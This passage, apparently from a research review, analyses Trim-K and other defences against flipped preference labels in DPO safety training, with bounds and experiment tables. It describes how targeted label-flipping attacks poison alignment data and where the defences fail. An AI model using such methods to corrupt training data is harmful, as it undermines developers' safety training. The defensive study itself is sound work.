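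Their method assumes that a correctly trained model would find flipped labels very unlikely. That is reasonable when a request is plainly for help with a crime. On a close case, a good model might favour the right response by only 60% to 40%, which makes a false label more plausible. With $\gamma$ still at 2, that label keeps 16% of its influence on training, compared with 0.01% when $p$ is 1%. If the model learns an attacker's labels early in training, it may then learn to ignore the correct ones.

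### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues avoid judging whether a label looks false. Their method, Trim-K, asks how much damage each pair could do if someone had flipped it. In a log-linear model, a flip shifts the pair's gradient by the same vector throughout training, so the developer can compute the length of that shift in advance:

$$s_i = \beta\,\|\Delta\psi_i\|$$

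The developer sorts the pairs by this score, deletes the $K$ highest, and trains with ordinary DPO on the rest. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the vector without changing its length, so an attacker can't lower the pair's score by flipping its label.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those in the top $K$ less weight. The pair ranked $r$ gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ makes the trimming gentler. With $K = 10$ and the ratio of $\tau$ to $K$ used in the experiments, the weights rise from 0.09 for the top pair to 0.79 for the tenth. Lower-ranked pairs keep a weight of 1.

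Trim-K comes with a guarantee against any attack of at most $K$ flips, even by someone who knows the defence. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score among $N$ pairs, and let $\delta$ be the highest score left after trimming. The average gradient then differs from the one that the full, correctly labelled dataset would give by at most

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)} + K\delta}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

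The first fraction limits the error from deleting pairs, and the second limits the effect of flips among the pairs that remain.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, $K$ is 10, the ten highest scores are all 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The bound is (2 + 1)/1,000 + 1/990, or about 0.004. With no defence, an attacker could do the most damage by flipping the ten highest-scoring pairs, which would move the average gradient by 2/1,000, or 0.002, if all ten shifts pointed the same way. The defended model's guarantee is therefore only half as strong as the undefended model's.

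This ordering holds for every dataset. Without a defence, the shift is at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$. The bound for Trim-K adds two nonnegative terms to that same sum, so it can never show that trimming helps.

The paper also gives a tighter bound that uses the actual error from deleting pairs. In the example, trimming would have the better guarantee if that error were below about 0.00099, but a developer would need the correct labels to compute the error. Yang and colleagues don't claim that their bounds show which defence is better, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

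### How well trimming worked

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 preference pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which they call a severe stress test. They trained log-linear models on frozen features from a small language model. Some versions added a penalty for moving away from the reference weights.

The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's response probabilities and those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on correct labels, calculated over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Zero means no difference. The targeted attack used the greedy method from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper to push the model towards weights the attacker had chosen.

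| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
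| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate.

Trim-K worked best against an attack on exactly the pairs it deletes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed 20,232 of the flipped pairs, but also 27,768 correct ones that would have counteracted the attack.

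The penalty produced most of the improvement against targeted flips, cutting the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.118. Deleting the same number of pairs at random gave a distance about 0.009 higher, so the scores contributed something. The penalty's drawback is that, even with no attack, it moved the model 0.069 away from ordinary DPO, further than 48,000 random flips did.

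WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for shifts in the data, did slightly better against the targeted attack than Trim-K with the penalty, and much better than Trim-K alone. They also ended up about 0.09 to 0.10 away without an attack, so they may learn less from labels of any kind.

### Smaller attacks and wrong guesses

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with smaller budgets on three datasets of 6,000 pairs each. These are the average distances for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, measured on two responses per prompt and so not comparable with the previous table:

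| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (5%) | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| 600 (10%) | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 1,200 (20%) | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| 1,800 (30%) | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |

On this dataset, adding trimming to the penalty gave almost no benefit. At 5%, the penalty did more damage than the attack. On the other two datasets, Trim-K with the penalty beat the penalty alone by a few thousandths at 30%, but at 5% it too was worse than no defence.

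Many of the attacks described earlier corrupted much less than 5% of the data. They usually targeted something narrow, such as one response or one trigger, so they would barely change a distance averaged over ordinary prompts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether trimming would stop such attacks.

A developer also has to guess $K$, and the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels. A higher guess deletes more correct pairs. With 20% of the Anthropic labels flipped, raising the guess from zero to 32% increased plain Trim-K's distance from 0.082 to 0.110. With the penalty, the distance stayed near 0.063, mainly because trimming had little effect. The researchers also chose the best $K$ by comparing each result with the clean model, which a real developer wouldn't have. For plain Trim-K, the best $K$ was zero in eight of nine runs.

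The last experiment replaced the log-linear model with a small neural network of 272 adjustable weights on top of frozen features. With 30% of labels flipped, the distance was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for Trim-K and the penalty together. Recomputing the scores every 500 training steps improved the combined result to 0.106. These results resemble those for the log-linear model, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the effect of a flip now changes during training. None of the experiments trained a whole language model.

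### Other defences against deliberate corruption

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also deletes a fixed share of pairs, but it picks the ones that fit worst by searching for the reward model and subset of pairs that best fit each other. This keeps influential pairs that fit the rest of the data, but an attacker's labels could survive if they agree with one another. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to several interacting agents, again with linear models.

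The adversary in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it. Its flips are limited, and the learner is given the limit. The learner fixes each label's weight before the label arrives, so, as in Trim-K, a false label can't influence its own weight.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) computes guarantees against an attacker who adapts as training proceeds, and tests them on a linear reward model with frozen features. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each labeller's preferences separately, then takes the median of each estimated number across labellers. If one of five labellers lies, each median is still within the range of the honest four. This method requires the developer to know who made each label, and each labeller to have labelled enough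 varied examples.

The main methods rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Which labels may be false | What the developer must know | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected DPO | random ones | the flip rate | log-linear models, with a weaker result for neural networks |
| SquareχPO | random ones | no flip rate | general models |
| Hölder-DPO | those a correctly trained model would find very unlikely | no flip rate | models close to the correctly trained one |
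| Deleting the worst-fitting pairs | any, up to a set share | that share | linear reward models |
| Trim-K | any $K$ | an upper limit on $K$ | log-linear DPO |

None of the five guarantees requires a trusted set. The two that allow an attacker to choose the labels apply only to linear or log-linear models.

### The price of dropping influential pairs

A pair scores high when its two responses differ greatly, such as a clear refusal and a full answer to a harmful request. Trim-K may therefore delete the clearest examples of what is unsafe. It may also delete pairs that teach the model to answer harmless questions instead of refusing them.

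The 36-pair dataset from earlier shows the trade-off. Without the length comparisons, it has eight pairs with a score of 1 and twenty with a score of 0.2, all favouring refusal. At the start of training, their combined push towards refusal is 6, which an attacker can cancel by flipping six labels. If the developer deletes six of the eight strongest pairs, the six most damaging label flips leave a push of 0.2, so the attack narrowly fails. But the deletion cuts the push from 6 to 3 even if no one attacks.

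The Stanford data show a similar drawback. When none of the labels were false, deleting 48,000 pairs by score moved the model further from the clean one than deleting 48,000 at random. Soft-Trim-K reduces this effect. On clean data, with no penalty and the same mistaken guess of 48,000 false labels, its distance from the clean model was 0.007, compared with 0.018 for Trim-K. But it lets any false labels among the top pairs keep some influence.

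A developer with a few hundred pairs can also have trusted experts check the highest-scoring pairs and keep them. In the example, checking all eight strong pairs would leave the attacker only the weak ones, and flipping six of those would reduce the push from 6 to 4.8. An attacker can evade many audits by choosing flips that look normal, but flipping a pair doesn't remove it from the highest-scoring pairs.

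The list's quality depends on the features used to build it. In the Stanford experiment, 35,256 pairs scored exactly zero, probably because the model processed only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined, and some prompts used all 256. If a safety dataset had the same problem, a refusal and a dangerous answer could have identical features, and nobody would check the pair.
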